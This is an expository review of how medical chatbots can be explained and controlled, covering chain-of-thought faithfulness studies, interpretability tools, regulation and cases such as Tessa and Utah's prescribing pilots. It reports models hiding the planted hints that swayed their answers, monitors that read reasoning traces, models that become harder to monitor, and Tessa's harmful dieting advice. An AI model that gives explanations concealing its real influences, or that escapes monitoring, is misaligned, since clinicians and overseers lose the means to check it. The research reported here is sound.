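One way to test a reasoning trace is to give the model a bad reason to choose an answer and see whether the trace mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a few worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models chose A more often and wrote reasoning that supported it, almost never mentioning the pattern. Across 13 kinds of task, biases of this sort lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. In the same year, Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it in *Measuring Faithfulness in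 Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The effect on the models' answers varied greatly between tasks, and larger models often depended less on their written reasoning.

Developers then began to train models to reason at length before answering. These models are better at disclosing what influenced their answers, but they still often leave it out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

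Afolabi and colleagues repeated both kinds of test with 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. The position of the correct answer in the examples no longer had much effect on the three commercial models, but an explicit hint did. When the researchers added a line saying that a particular wrong option was correct, ChatGPT chose it in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. A model's training to follow instructions may excuse the wrong answer, but it doesn't excuse an explanation that presents that answer as a clinical judgment.

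A larger experiment separates the reasoning trace from the reply a user sees. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. In one version, the sentence was a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option. In the other, it simply asserted that the wrong option was right. For 1,153 of the questions, they then checked whether the model's text mentioned the misleading sentence.

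| Model | Misleading sentence | Chose the wrong option it supported | Visible reply didn't mention it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Fabricated evidence | 63% | 10% |
| | Bare assertion | 73% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Fabricated evidence | 43% | 54% |
| | Bare assertion | 62% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | Fabricated evidence | 21% | 52% |
| | Bare assertion | 49% | 87% |

The replies mentioned the sentence with the stronger effect less often than the other one. In the two models whose reasoning traces the researchers could read, 81% to 98% of traces mentioned the misleading sentence, far more than the replies did. GPT-5.4 is missing from that comparison because OpenAI, like other leading developers, withholds its models' full traces. A clinic that buys access to such a model can usually read only the replies, which are less informative than the traces.

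The effect of the misleading sentence also depended on its stated source. A bare assertion raised GPT-5.4's choice of the wrong option by 71 percentage points when it was attributed to an authority, but by only 4 points when it was attributed to a patient. A parent's mistaken guess may therefore do less harm than an error that an earlier doctor left in the child's record.

Linzmayer and Elhadad also tested how much better a monitor detects corrupted answers from the trace than from the visible reply. A second, weaker model read one or the other and judged whether something other than the clinical evidence had steered the answer. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of clean answers, this monitor caught 78% of gpt-oss-120b's corrupted answers from the trace, but at most 32% of any model's from the reply. The 78% is optimistic because the researchers gave the monitor a description of warning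 signs that they had drawn up from the same data. Without that description, it caught 46%.

Some traces never mentioned the misleading sentence and still led to the wrong answer. To find out how, the researchers took 40 of these traces from the smallest model, cut each one off at successive points, and pasted the beginning onto the same question without the misleading sentence. They then let the model finish the answer 30 times. If the sentence had not influenced the beginning, the model should have been free to answer correctly. When the sentence had presented fabricated evidence, the wrong answer became more likely than not about a third of the way through a typical trace. When it had been a bare assertion, this happened only about 70% of the way through, which may partly reflect that models often settle on an answer late. The traces therefore carried the sentence's influence without mentioning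 it, so a reader would see real steps toward the answer but miss what had prompted them.

### Deleting the evidence or the reasoning

Besides using planted hints to test whether an explanation leaves something out, researchers have tested whether what it does mention affected the answer. Afolabi and colleagues asked their three models for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question, then blacked out one quotation at a time. This changed the answer only about 10% of the time.

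Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, did much the same with six models and 150 questions. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed each concept from the question in turn. They scored the explanation by the share of deletions that changed the answer:

$$\text{CFS} = \frac{\text{number of cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer}}{\text{number of cited concepts}}$$

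The average was 0.233, so fewer than one in four cited concepts was necessary. In one example, GPT-4o-mini diagnosed a newborn with DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited the baby's facial features and heart defect among its reasons. Removing the facial features from the question didn't change the answer, but removing the heart defect did.

Low scores like these are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they seem, because deleting one clue at a time can't detect a reason when the remaining clues are enough for the same answer. One of Afolabi and colleagues' questions describes a baby with recurrent infections, light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in the white blood cells, which together point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome. If any one of these clues were missing, a specialist would probably make the same diagnosis from the rest, yet a specialist who had all of them would be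 right to cite them all.

The same problem may explain the most striking result in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, that correct answers scored lower than incorrect ones (0.212 against 0.398). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them later. But questions that models get right probably contain more clues than they need, and a model that is nearly evenly split between two answers may switch after any edit. In the DiGeorge example, the researchers count the syndrome itself as a concept whose deletion changed the answer, although the case as printed never names it, so some of the changes may be noise. Their advice to treat explanations as "hypotheses about reasoning rather than evidence of reasoning" still seems sound.

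A better-designed test changes the facts of the case and checks both the reasoning and the answer. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited questions from four medical benchmarks, for example changing "reports fever" to "does not report fever" or "acute" to "chronic". Two clinicians reviewed a sample of 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. A model could therefore reasonably keep its answer, but its reasoning should mention the new fact. Across 11 open models, 72.9% of the edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer. One model, asked about preventing *chronic* mountain sickness, reasoned about the acute kind.

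The researchers also altered the reasoning by deleting steps, reordering them or replacing a decisive word, then had 14 models continue from the altered text. Accuracy barely changed. For nine of the models, they also compared answers with and without written reasoning, and the median model did no better with it. They call reasoning that doesn't drive the answer "decorative". This is a narrower criticism than calling it unfaithful, because reasoning that plays no part in producing an answer may still describe the medicine correctly and help a clinician check the answer.

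Most of these models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the commercial ones, such as GPT-4o, are well behind the current best models. The 72.9% excludes the commercial models because the researchers kept only their answers. Written reasoning may also be least useful on multiple-choice questions, because a model can often recall the answer directly. A chatbot could depend more on its written reasoning in a consultation where it has to combine facts from 20 messages. Linzmayer and Elhadad cite experiments in which monitors worked well when a task forced the model to write out its misbehaviour in its reasoning.

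Newer models need to write down less of their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Reasoning traces remain the best readable evidence of why a model gave an answer, but they can't replace the first chatbot's log, because the reply need not follow from the trace and the trace can omit what most influenced the answer.

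### Looking inside the network

Instead of reading what a model writes, researchers can read its activations. For several years the most ambitious interpretability researchers hoped to break a whole network down into understandable parts. This proved difficult, and two leading teams have since turned to more modest goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems it could solve directly. A year later Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

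Cammarata disagrees with the retreat. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He attributes that evidence to ordinary, mostly fixable faults in one old image model, and says that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. He presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to explain why a model told one parent to let the child rest.

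The most readable of the new methods turns activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first receives an activation $h$ from the original model and writes a description $z$ of it. The second sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards both for making the recovered activation, $R(z)$, close to the original. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

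$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the description was no better than guessing the average. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so they failed to recover 20 to 40% of the variation from the text.

In one of their cases, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested the model had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the team to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English with replies still in the original language. A clinic investigating a dangerous answer would want to trace it to its source in the same way.

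The method is far less dependable than that case suggests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an automated investigator found the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool, and in under 3% without it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to make a model end a couplet with "mouse" instead of "rabbit", the edit worked about half the time. The descriptions can also include invented details. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. In a medical case, an investigator could catch an invented symptom by rereading the conversation, but an invented reason would be much harder to catch. A language model writes these descriptions, so they can be plausible without being faithful. Unlike with an ordinary rationale, however, researchers can measure how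 much of the activation they capture.

Other tools do not generate sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved way to list the concepts a model represents partway through its computation, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. According to Lindsey, some of the monitors Anthropic already has in everyday use rely on methods that translate activations into text, but these methods are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

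For now, internal analysis is mainly useful to investigators, who have time to follow up several leads and confirm them by other means. It is much less practical for the treating clinician, because reading one activation takes hundreds of tokens of generated text, and every token of a consultation produces new activations. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a clinic renting a commercial model doesn't have.

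### IADDx and its graph of diseases

Some researchers prefer to build the explanation into the system. In *Medical Dialogue Generation via Intuitive-then-Analytical Differential Diagnosis*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2024) argue that clinicians and patients are unlikely to accept replies without a clear diagnostic basis. Their system, IADDx, makes a differential diagnosis before it writes a reply, and they say this stage offers a "faithful and plausible interpretation".

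IADDx works in three stages. First, a language model such as GPT-4 picks out the medical statements in the conversation, and a search program finds similar past cases and matching disease descriptions, producing a rough list of 50 candidate diseases. Next, a classifier shortens the list using a graph that links body systems to organs, organs to diseases, and diseases to symptoms. Finally, the system predicts which dialogue acts the reply should perform, fetches encyclopedia passages about the remaining diseases, and gives these to a text generator together with the conversation.

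In the printed example, a patient describes pain in the upper abdomen, a burning feeling and something like acid reflux. IADDx lists four candidate diagnoses, all forms of reflux or conditions caused by it. It also shows a path from the digestive system to the stomach, then to two of the diseases and their symptoms. The reply names gastroesophageal reflux disease and recommends three drugs.

The claim of faithfulness has a real basis in the classifier. In simplified notation, it computes the score of disease $j$ as

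$$\text{score}_j = \sum_e a_e\, w_{ej}$$

where $a_e$ is the attention that the patient's statements give to entity $e$ in the graph, and $w_{ej}$ is how strongly that entity counts for the disease. Everything that affects the score passes through these terms, so an engineer could list exactly what each entity contributed.

Xu, Hou and colleagues build the displayed path from the entities with high attention, $a_e$, and leave out the weight $w_{ej}$, so the path doesn't reflect how much each entity contributes to the score. Suppose "acid reflux" has an attention of 0.6 and a weight of 0.1, while "burning sensation" has 0.2 and 2.0. The first contributes 0.06 to the score and the second 0.40, yet a path based on attention would favour acid reflux. Training also pushes the attention towards a pattern that the researchers specify in advance, which makes the path look sensible to a doctor but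 doesn't ensure that the entities on it decided the diagnosis. The system also blends each entity's representation with those of its neighbours before classification, so part of what "stomach" contributes may come from a nearby symptom in the graph.

The explanation has a bigger gap between the diagnosis and the reply. The text generator reads the whole conversation, and it receives the candidate diseases only through the encyclopedia passages. No component records which of the four diseases the reply will name. According to the paper, IADDx "can implicitly select the most likely disease". A patient who has just received three drug names would want this selection explained, but it happens inside a neural text generator, as it does in an end-to-end chatbot.

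Xu, Hou and colleagues tested the system with parts removed, using conversations about digestive complaints. Disease F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of listed diseases that are correct with the share of correct diseases that are listed. BLEU-1 measures how many words the reply shares with the doctor's.

| Version | Disease F1 | BLEU-1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full IADDx | 43.50 | 43.17 |
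| Without the graph | 42.61 | 43.13 |
| Without the second stage | 37.01 | 43.02 |
| Without any differential diagnosis | – | 42.21 |

The second stage improves the diagnosis considerably, but the graph adds less than a point. The replies hardly change on this measure even without the diagnosis, but a reply could keep most of its words while naming a different disease. Swapping the list of candidates for a wrong one would show whether the reply follows it, but the paper reports no such test.

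Three physicians compared replies to 100 cases and preferred IADDx to the earlier systems. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated its overall quality 3.83, against 3.59 for the next best, but the accuracy of its medical knowledge only 2.41, against 2.26. Unlike a single-model chatbot, IADDx gives a clinician a list of diseases to confirm or rule out, which the clinician can inspect. That list can be useful without faithfully explaining the reply.

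### Whether medicine needs explanations at all

Doctors rely on many treatments they can't fully explain, and some philosophers see no reason to hold software to a higher standard. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Medical theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong. London would therefore judge a diagnostic system by its accuracy and reliability, measured carefully for its intended task, and wouldn't sacrifice accuracy for explanations.

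Medical history supports his distrust of good stories. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that such beats lead to sudden death. In 1989, a large trial found that two of these drugs suppressed the beats but increased deaths.

But a doctor who doesn't know how aspirin works can still say why a particular patient should take it. The patient has had a heart attack, for example, and trials have shown that aspirin helps such patients. With an end-to-end chatbot, the reason for giving this advice to this patient is missing. Aspirin also stays the same from year to year, whereas a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight. London could fairly reply that the clinic should then test it again, but repeated testing makes his standard expensive to meet.

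Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam agree with much of London's conclusion for a different reason. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), they argue that explanations produced after the fact can't justify individual decisions. For example, a heat map on a chest X-ray marks the area that influenced a diagnosis of pneumonia. It doesn't show what in that area mattered, and doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked at themselves. They recommend thorough testing instead, and see explanations mainly as a tool for developers and auditors. The experiments of 2026 strengthen their case, because a chatbot's written rationale gives the doctor a fluent reason that may be wrong, where a heat map leaves the doctor to guess what mattered.

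In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin observes that a separate explanation can't match its model perfectly, or it would be the model. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are. She wants developers to use models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or scoring systems. In her view, these often predict as well as complicated models when the data are structured and the features have a clear meaning.

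Reading a model's rules can reveal dangerous errors that accuracy tests miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A rule-learning program found that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the hospital's records because doctors sent these patients straight to intensive care, but a system that acted on the rule would have sent them home. The researchers caught the problem because they could read the rule, whereas testing it on more records from the same hospital would have confirmed it. A trial in which the system made real decisions might also have exposed the problem, but only by harming patients.

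Later writers have mostly refined these positions. Durán and Jongsma, in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), hold that a reliable process can justify believing a result nobody can explain, but isn't enough to justify acting on it, since a doctor still has to consider what is desirable for the patient. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021), object that a doctor who follows an opaque system can't give patients the information they need to make their own choices. Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), would rather regulators demand clinical trial evidence than explanations constructed afterwards.

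Each argument applies better to some steps of a chatbot's work than to others. London's is strongest when the result is easy to check, as with a diagnosis that a laboratory test will soon confirm. It is weaker when the chatbot fails to ask a question, because nobody may notice the omission until a child falls seriously ill. Rudin's argument concerns structured data, which includes a dialogue state but not a parent's message. Once a system has reduced the conversation to entries such as "fever: present" and "fast breathing: not yet asked about", a policy that people can read may choose the next question as well as an opaque one would. Turning a parent's sentences into those entries still requires a language model, and a clinic has little except measured accuracy by which to judge that step.

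## What controllability requires in clinical use

A clinic also has to measure whether a chatbot follows its rules. If it forbids the chatbot to recommend antibiotics, it needs to know how often the chatbot recommends them anyway. Engineers often call a system controllable because they can edit one of its components, as MEDCOD's developers did with the expert system that chooses its questions, but being able to edit a component doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will follow the clinic's rules.

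### A share of whole consultations

For a stated rule $R$, controllability is the share of whole consultations in which the rule holds from the first message to the last:

$$C_R = P_{x \sim D}(R \text{ holds throughout the consultation with patient } x)$$

Here $D$ is the group of patients from which $x$ comes. The result depends heavily on who is in that group, so a developer should report one figure for realistic patients, who behave like those the clinic sees, and another for insistent ones. For example, one parent might ask once whether a two-year-old needs an antibiotic, while another might write four times that the last doctor prescribed amoxicillin, and demand the dose. Linzmayer and Elhadad's results for claims attributed to an authority suggest that the second parent is probably the harder test.

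Testers need to look at whole consultations because some violations are omissions. For example, a chatbot may be required to ask about fast breathing before it gives advice. If it doesn't ask, each reply can still look harmless on its own, and only someone who reads the replies in order will notice the omission.

The rule also has to be specific enough to check, such as "name no prescription drug" rather than "be careful with medicines." Even with a clear rule, the person or program judging the conversations makes mistakes. If 5% of consultations break the rule and the judge misses a fifth of those, measured compliance is 96% instead of 95%.

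A perfect test result still leaves room for failures. If a chatbot obeys the rule in all of $n$ test consultations, the highest failure rate $f$ that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the solution of

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

About 300 flawless consultations are therefore enough to support a claim of 99%, but a claim of 99.9% takes about 3,000.

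### Seven requirements

A clinic needs more than one rule, and it needs ways to change its rules and investigate failures. For the feverish two-year-old, the requirements might look like this:

| Requirement | Example | What to count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on scope | The chatbot recommends no prescription drug | Consultations in which it recommends one |
| Questions it must ask | It asks about fast breathing before it gives advice | Consultations in which the advice comes first |
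| Approved content | It states the dose of paracetamol only in the clinic's own words | Consultations in which the wording differs |
| Handover in an emergency | If the parent reports blue lips, it stops advising and directs them to emergency help | Missed emergencies, and false alarms |
| Revision | When a guideline lowers the temperature at which a doctor must see the child, it uses the new figure from that day | Consultations that use the old figure, and other rules that the change broke |
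| Reproducibility | An engineer can rerun the consultation and get the same replies | Reruns that differ |
| A record for review | An investigator can find the messages, the model version and the rules in force | Consultations with something missing |

A chatbot could satisfy the scope rule perfectly by refusing to discuss medicine, but it would help nobody. One that sent every feverish child to hospital would miss no emergencies among them but would be just as unhelpful, so the table includes false alarms as well as missed emergencies. The right limit depends on the service. For instance, Google's g-AMIE may take a patient's history but may not give individualized medical advice.

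It is easier to check that a chatbot asked a question than to check that the answer affected its advice. A chatbot can satisfy the rule in the table by asking about fast breathing, and still recommend rest after learning that the child is breathing fast. The clinic needs a second rule for what the chatbot must do when the answer is "yes".

Approved content is easiest to guarantee when experts have written the replies in advance, as in systems with editable answer banks. These replies are also easier to revise. When a temperature needs updating, an editor can replace the old figure with the new one. Retraining an end-to-end chatbot to use the new figure can also change its other answers, so the clinic would have to repeat the tests for every rule, including those it didn't intend to change.

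Engineers can make a chatbot's replies reproducible by fixing the random seed used to sample tokens, or by having the model always choose the most likely token. Either method works only while they can still run the same version of the model, and the supplier of a commercial model may withdraw it. An investigator can then only estimate how a similar model would have replied. A reproducible chatbot isn't necessarily safe, since it will repeat a dangerous reply exactly.

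A log of messages can show that a chatbot broke a rule, but identifying the step at fault also requires a record of the dialogue state and the chosen acts. If the log has "fast breathing: present" next to the chosen act "advise rest", the fault lies in the policy. If it has "fast breathing: absent" although the parent wrote that the child was breathing fast, the fault lies in the understanding step.

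### From one reply to twenty

Developers often test single replies, because these are cheaper to produce and judge than consultations. If each reply obeys a rule with probability $p$ and failures are independent, then all $n$ replies in a consultation obey it with probability $p^n$. With $p$ at 99.5% and 20 replies, that is

$$0.995^{20} \approx 0.905$$

If failures are independent, even a chatbot that breaks a rule in only one reply in 200 will break it at least once in almost one in ten consultations of 20 replies. To keep the rule throughout 99% of consultations, it must follow the rule in $0.99^{1/20}$, or about 99.95%, of its replies, which allows about one failure in 2,000.

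| Obeys the rule per reply | 5 replies | 20 replies | 40 replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 66.9% |
| 99.5% | 97.5% | 90.5% | 81.8% |
| 99.95% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

In practice, failures are unlikely to be independent. The same wording may cause the chatbot to fail each time the patient uses it. Once a model has broken a rule, its bad reply also stays in the conversation, and because of the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, the model may well break the rule again.

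Clustering of this kind makes the overall figure look better because fewer consultations contain a failure. At a failure rate of 0.5% per reply, a consultation of 20 replies has 0.1 failures on average, however the failures are distributed. If no consultation has more than one failure, 10% of consultations are affected, which is the maximum. If failures are independent, 9.5% are affected, which is close to that maximum. If failures occur only in consultations where every reply fails, 0.5% are affected.

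But clustered failures are much worse for some patients. Suppose that 5% of patients are insistent and the chatbot breaks the rule in 10% of its replies to them, but never with anyone else. The average failure rate is still 0.5% per reply, and the rule now holds throughout 95.6% of all consultations. Among insistent patients, it holds throughout only 12% of 20-reply consultations, because $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. These may be the patients who most need the rule's protection, such as someone with an eating disorder who keeps asking for a stricter diet.

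A per-reply average cannot distinguish these cases, so a developer has to test whole consultations and report the results for insistent patients separately. Failures can also cluster in time. If a supplier's update makes the model mishandle a rule, every later consultation is at risk, and a good record from before the update is no longer much use.

### Tessa

That is roughly what happened to Tessa, a chatbot of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) in the United States. According to WIRED, NEDA had offered it as a free resource since February 2022, and the company now called Cass supplied it. Tessa was based on research published in 2021, in which a chatbot helped reduce women's concerns about their weight and shape. NPR (2023) reported that the version the researchers studied was rule-based and had a limited number of prewritten replies. They chose this design because they didn't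 consider AI ready for people with eating disorders.

In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, who had an eating disorder, asked Tessa whether there was a safe way to lose weight without triggering it. Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* reports that Tessa said yes and recommended eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned, to lose one or two pounds a week. Many people would find this advice unremarkable, but it was dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, so a general filter for harmful content could easily have let it through.

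Maxwell posted about the conversation, and NEDA took Tessa down. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told VentureBeat that 5,289 people had used what she called a "closed product" and that NEDA had seen nothing like this before. She also said that Cass had noticed unusual activity, which suggested an attack by malicious users or bots. An attack wouldn't explain Maxwell's experience very well, since any user might ask the questions she asked. The user count is also weak evidence of safety, because it probably includes people who used Tessa while it still had only its script, and NEDA could count only the failures it noticed.

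Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, told NPR that the company changed the chatbot, Tessa, in 2022 as part of a "systems upgrade". It added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI and could therefore compose new replies. Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said that Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. She repeated this denial to the Wall Street Journal, according to Futurism. Both accounts could be true, because a contract can permit upgrades that the customer is never told about.

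Because its replies were prewritten, the original script met the requirement for approved content almost automatically. NEDA lost that control when its supplier could replace the script with a generator without NEDA's approval. Prewritten replies therefore protect patients only as long as the clinic also controls changes to the software. A short set of test conversations, rerun every week with questions like Maxwell's, might have revealed the new feature months earlier.

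### The FDA's test for decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In December 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA sets out its current interpretation of that exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January.

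Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA regulates decision support software as a device unless it qualifies for an exemption. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out the other three: the software must be intended to display or analyse medical information, to support or make recommendations to a healthcare professional, and to let that professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat an individual patient.

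The 2026 revision loosened some of this. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the FDA now more explicitly lets exempt software give a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency also removed most of the language under which software for urgent decisions automatically lost the exemption. According to the National Law Review, it now considers urgency and the degree of automation when judging whether a clinician can really review the basis for a recommendation. Urgency matters because a nurse with 30 seconds to decide can't review much, however well the software documents its reasons.

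The legal test is easier to pass than a test of faithful explanation. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers disclose the software's intended use, the patients it is for, the inputs it needs, and a plain-language description of how they developed and validated the algorithm. A doctor can use this information to judge whether a recommendation is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the stated reasons produced the recommendation.

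However, the exemption covers only software for healthcare professionals, and most of these chatbots talk to patients. A chatbot could qualify if it drafts advice about the child's fever for a nurse, who checks it against a guideline, but not if it sends the advice straight to the parent. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulation, describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory". In any case, most patients couldn't perform the review on which the exemption depends.

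### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with oversight more directly. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. Article 13 requires the provider of such a system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and foreseeable risks. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically.

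These duties correspond quite closely to the needs for handover and for a record. They don't require the provider to build an explicit dialogue policy, and they set no minimum share of consultations in which a rule must hold. An end-to-end chatbot with good instructions, a competent supervisor and a stop button could probably comply. But it is hard to see how anyone could oversee thousands of simultaneous conversations as Article 14 describes unless the system picks out the ones that need attention.

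Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure that people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duties for high-risk medical devices begin later, on 2 August 2027 in the 2024 text. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them to August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, a clinic that buys a chatbot in December 2026 can't yet rely on those duties.

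### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further than either set of rules in one respect, by tying the amount of human review to a count of cases. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain state rules for a company for a year while it collects data. Under one such suspension, the company Doctronic has been using an AI system to renew prescriptions since January 2026.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets terms for a system that renews prescriptions. Patients first prove who they are and photograph the pill bottle or an old label, and the system checks a database for a more recent prescription. It then has to cover eight topics, including side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If everything fits the guidelines, it renews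 the medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. A case goes to a physician if the information conflicts, the system detects a possible complication, or the patient or pharmacist asks for one. Doctronic promises to log every decision point.

Two later pilots follow the same plan with narrower lists. Legion renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. Nolla Health, whose pilot began on 5 October 2026, starts new prescriptions, but only for creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne.

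| Pilot | A physician approves before the prescription goes out | A physician reviews afterwards | Later review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | A random sample each month |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | About 500 more, daily | A sample each week |

A short list of treatments limits a system's scope effectively because a program can check every prescription against it. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports Nolla's statement that its system can select only from preapproved treatment pathways. The system can still select the wrong pathway for a patient. For example, doctors generally avoid retinoid creams in pregnancy, so if the list includes one, the system also has to ask about pregnancy before prescribing it.

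Doctronic's list is much longer, at about 190 medicines, and some of them need care. As signed, it includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, as well as flecainide, one of the two heart drugs that increased deaths in the 1989 trial of heart attack survivors. Flecainide still helps some patients without serious heart disease, so deciding whether to renew it requires finding out whether the patient's heart has changed. Utah has since removed one drug from the list, according to the state's slides, a small example of the revisions a clinic needs to be able to make.

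The case counts can rule out frequent errors but not rare ones. If physicians found nothing wrong in Nolla's first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. For 250 cases the limit is 1.2%, and for 1,000 it is 0.3%. That may be good enough for acne creams, where most mistakes are mild and the patient has a check-in every week, but it is less reassuring for a blood thinner.

Only Legion has a published pass mark. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to agree with Legion's system in over 98% of the first 250 requests and over 99% of the next 1,000. A system that passed the first stage with four disagreements could still have a true disagreement rate of about 4%. Doctronic's agreement lists how often physicians agree with its system as a benchmark, but doesn't specify a required rate. Legion's system must also hand the patient over to a clinician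 at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

Doctronic would not have met Legion's standard in its first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The state's slides describe the system as generally too cautious, but caution can't explain the other 9%, where the system recommended renewal and the physician disagreed. Some of that 9% is probably ordinary disagreement among doctors, since the same slides report that physicians agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. The company has since claimed 97% agreement and no adverse events.

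Reviewing prescriptions before they went out worked as intended here, because a physician could stop the renewals in that 9%. When physicians review them afterwards, the patient may already have the medicine. And when physicians read only 5 to 10% of renewals each month, any single bad renewal has at least a 90% chance of going unread.

Utah has been slow to loosen its control. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated in an update that every request still needed a clinician's authorization and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic classed its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. But outside testers trying to trick the system had found potential vulnerabilities. The Office replied that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and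 that hard stops prevent the release of controlled substances. A measure of controllability should separate results for realistic users from results for hostile ones. The Office's summary does this, but it gives no rate for either group.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites data published by the radio station KUER showing 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. It also states that physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines, whereas the agreement refers to the first 250 patients overall. Counting by group is much better, because otherwise a system could complete its supervised period on blood pressure tablets alone and then renew a blood thinner for the first time without a physician's approval.

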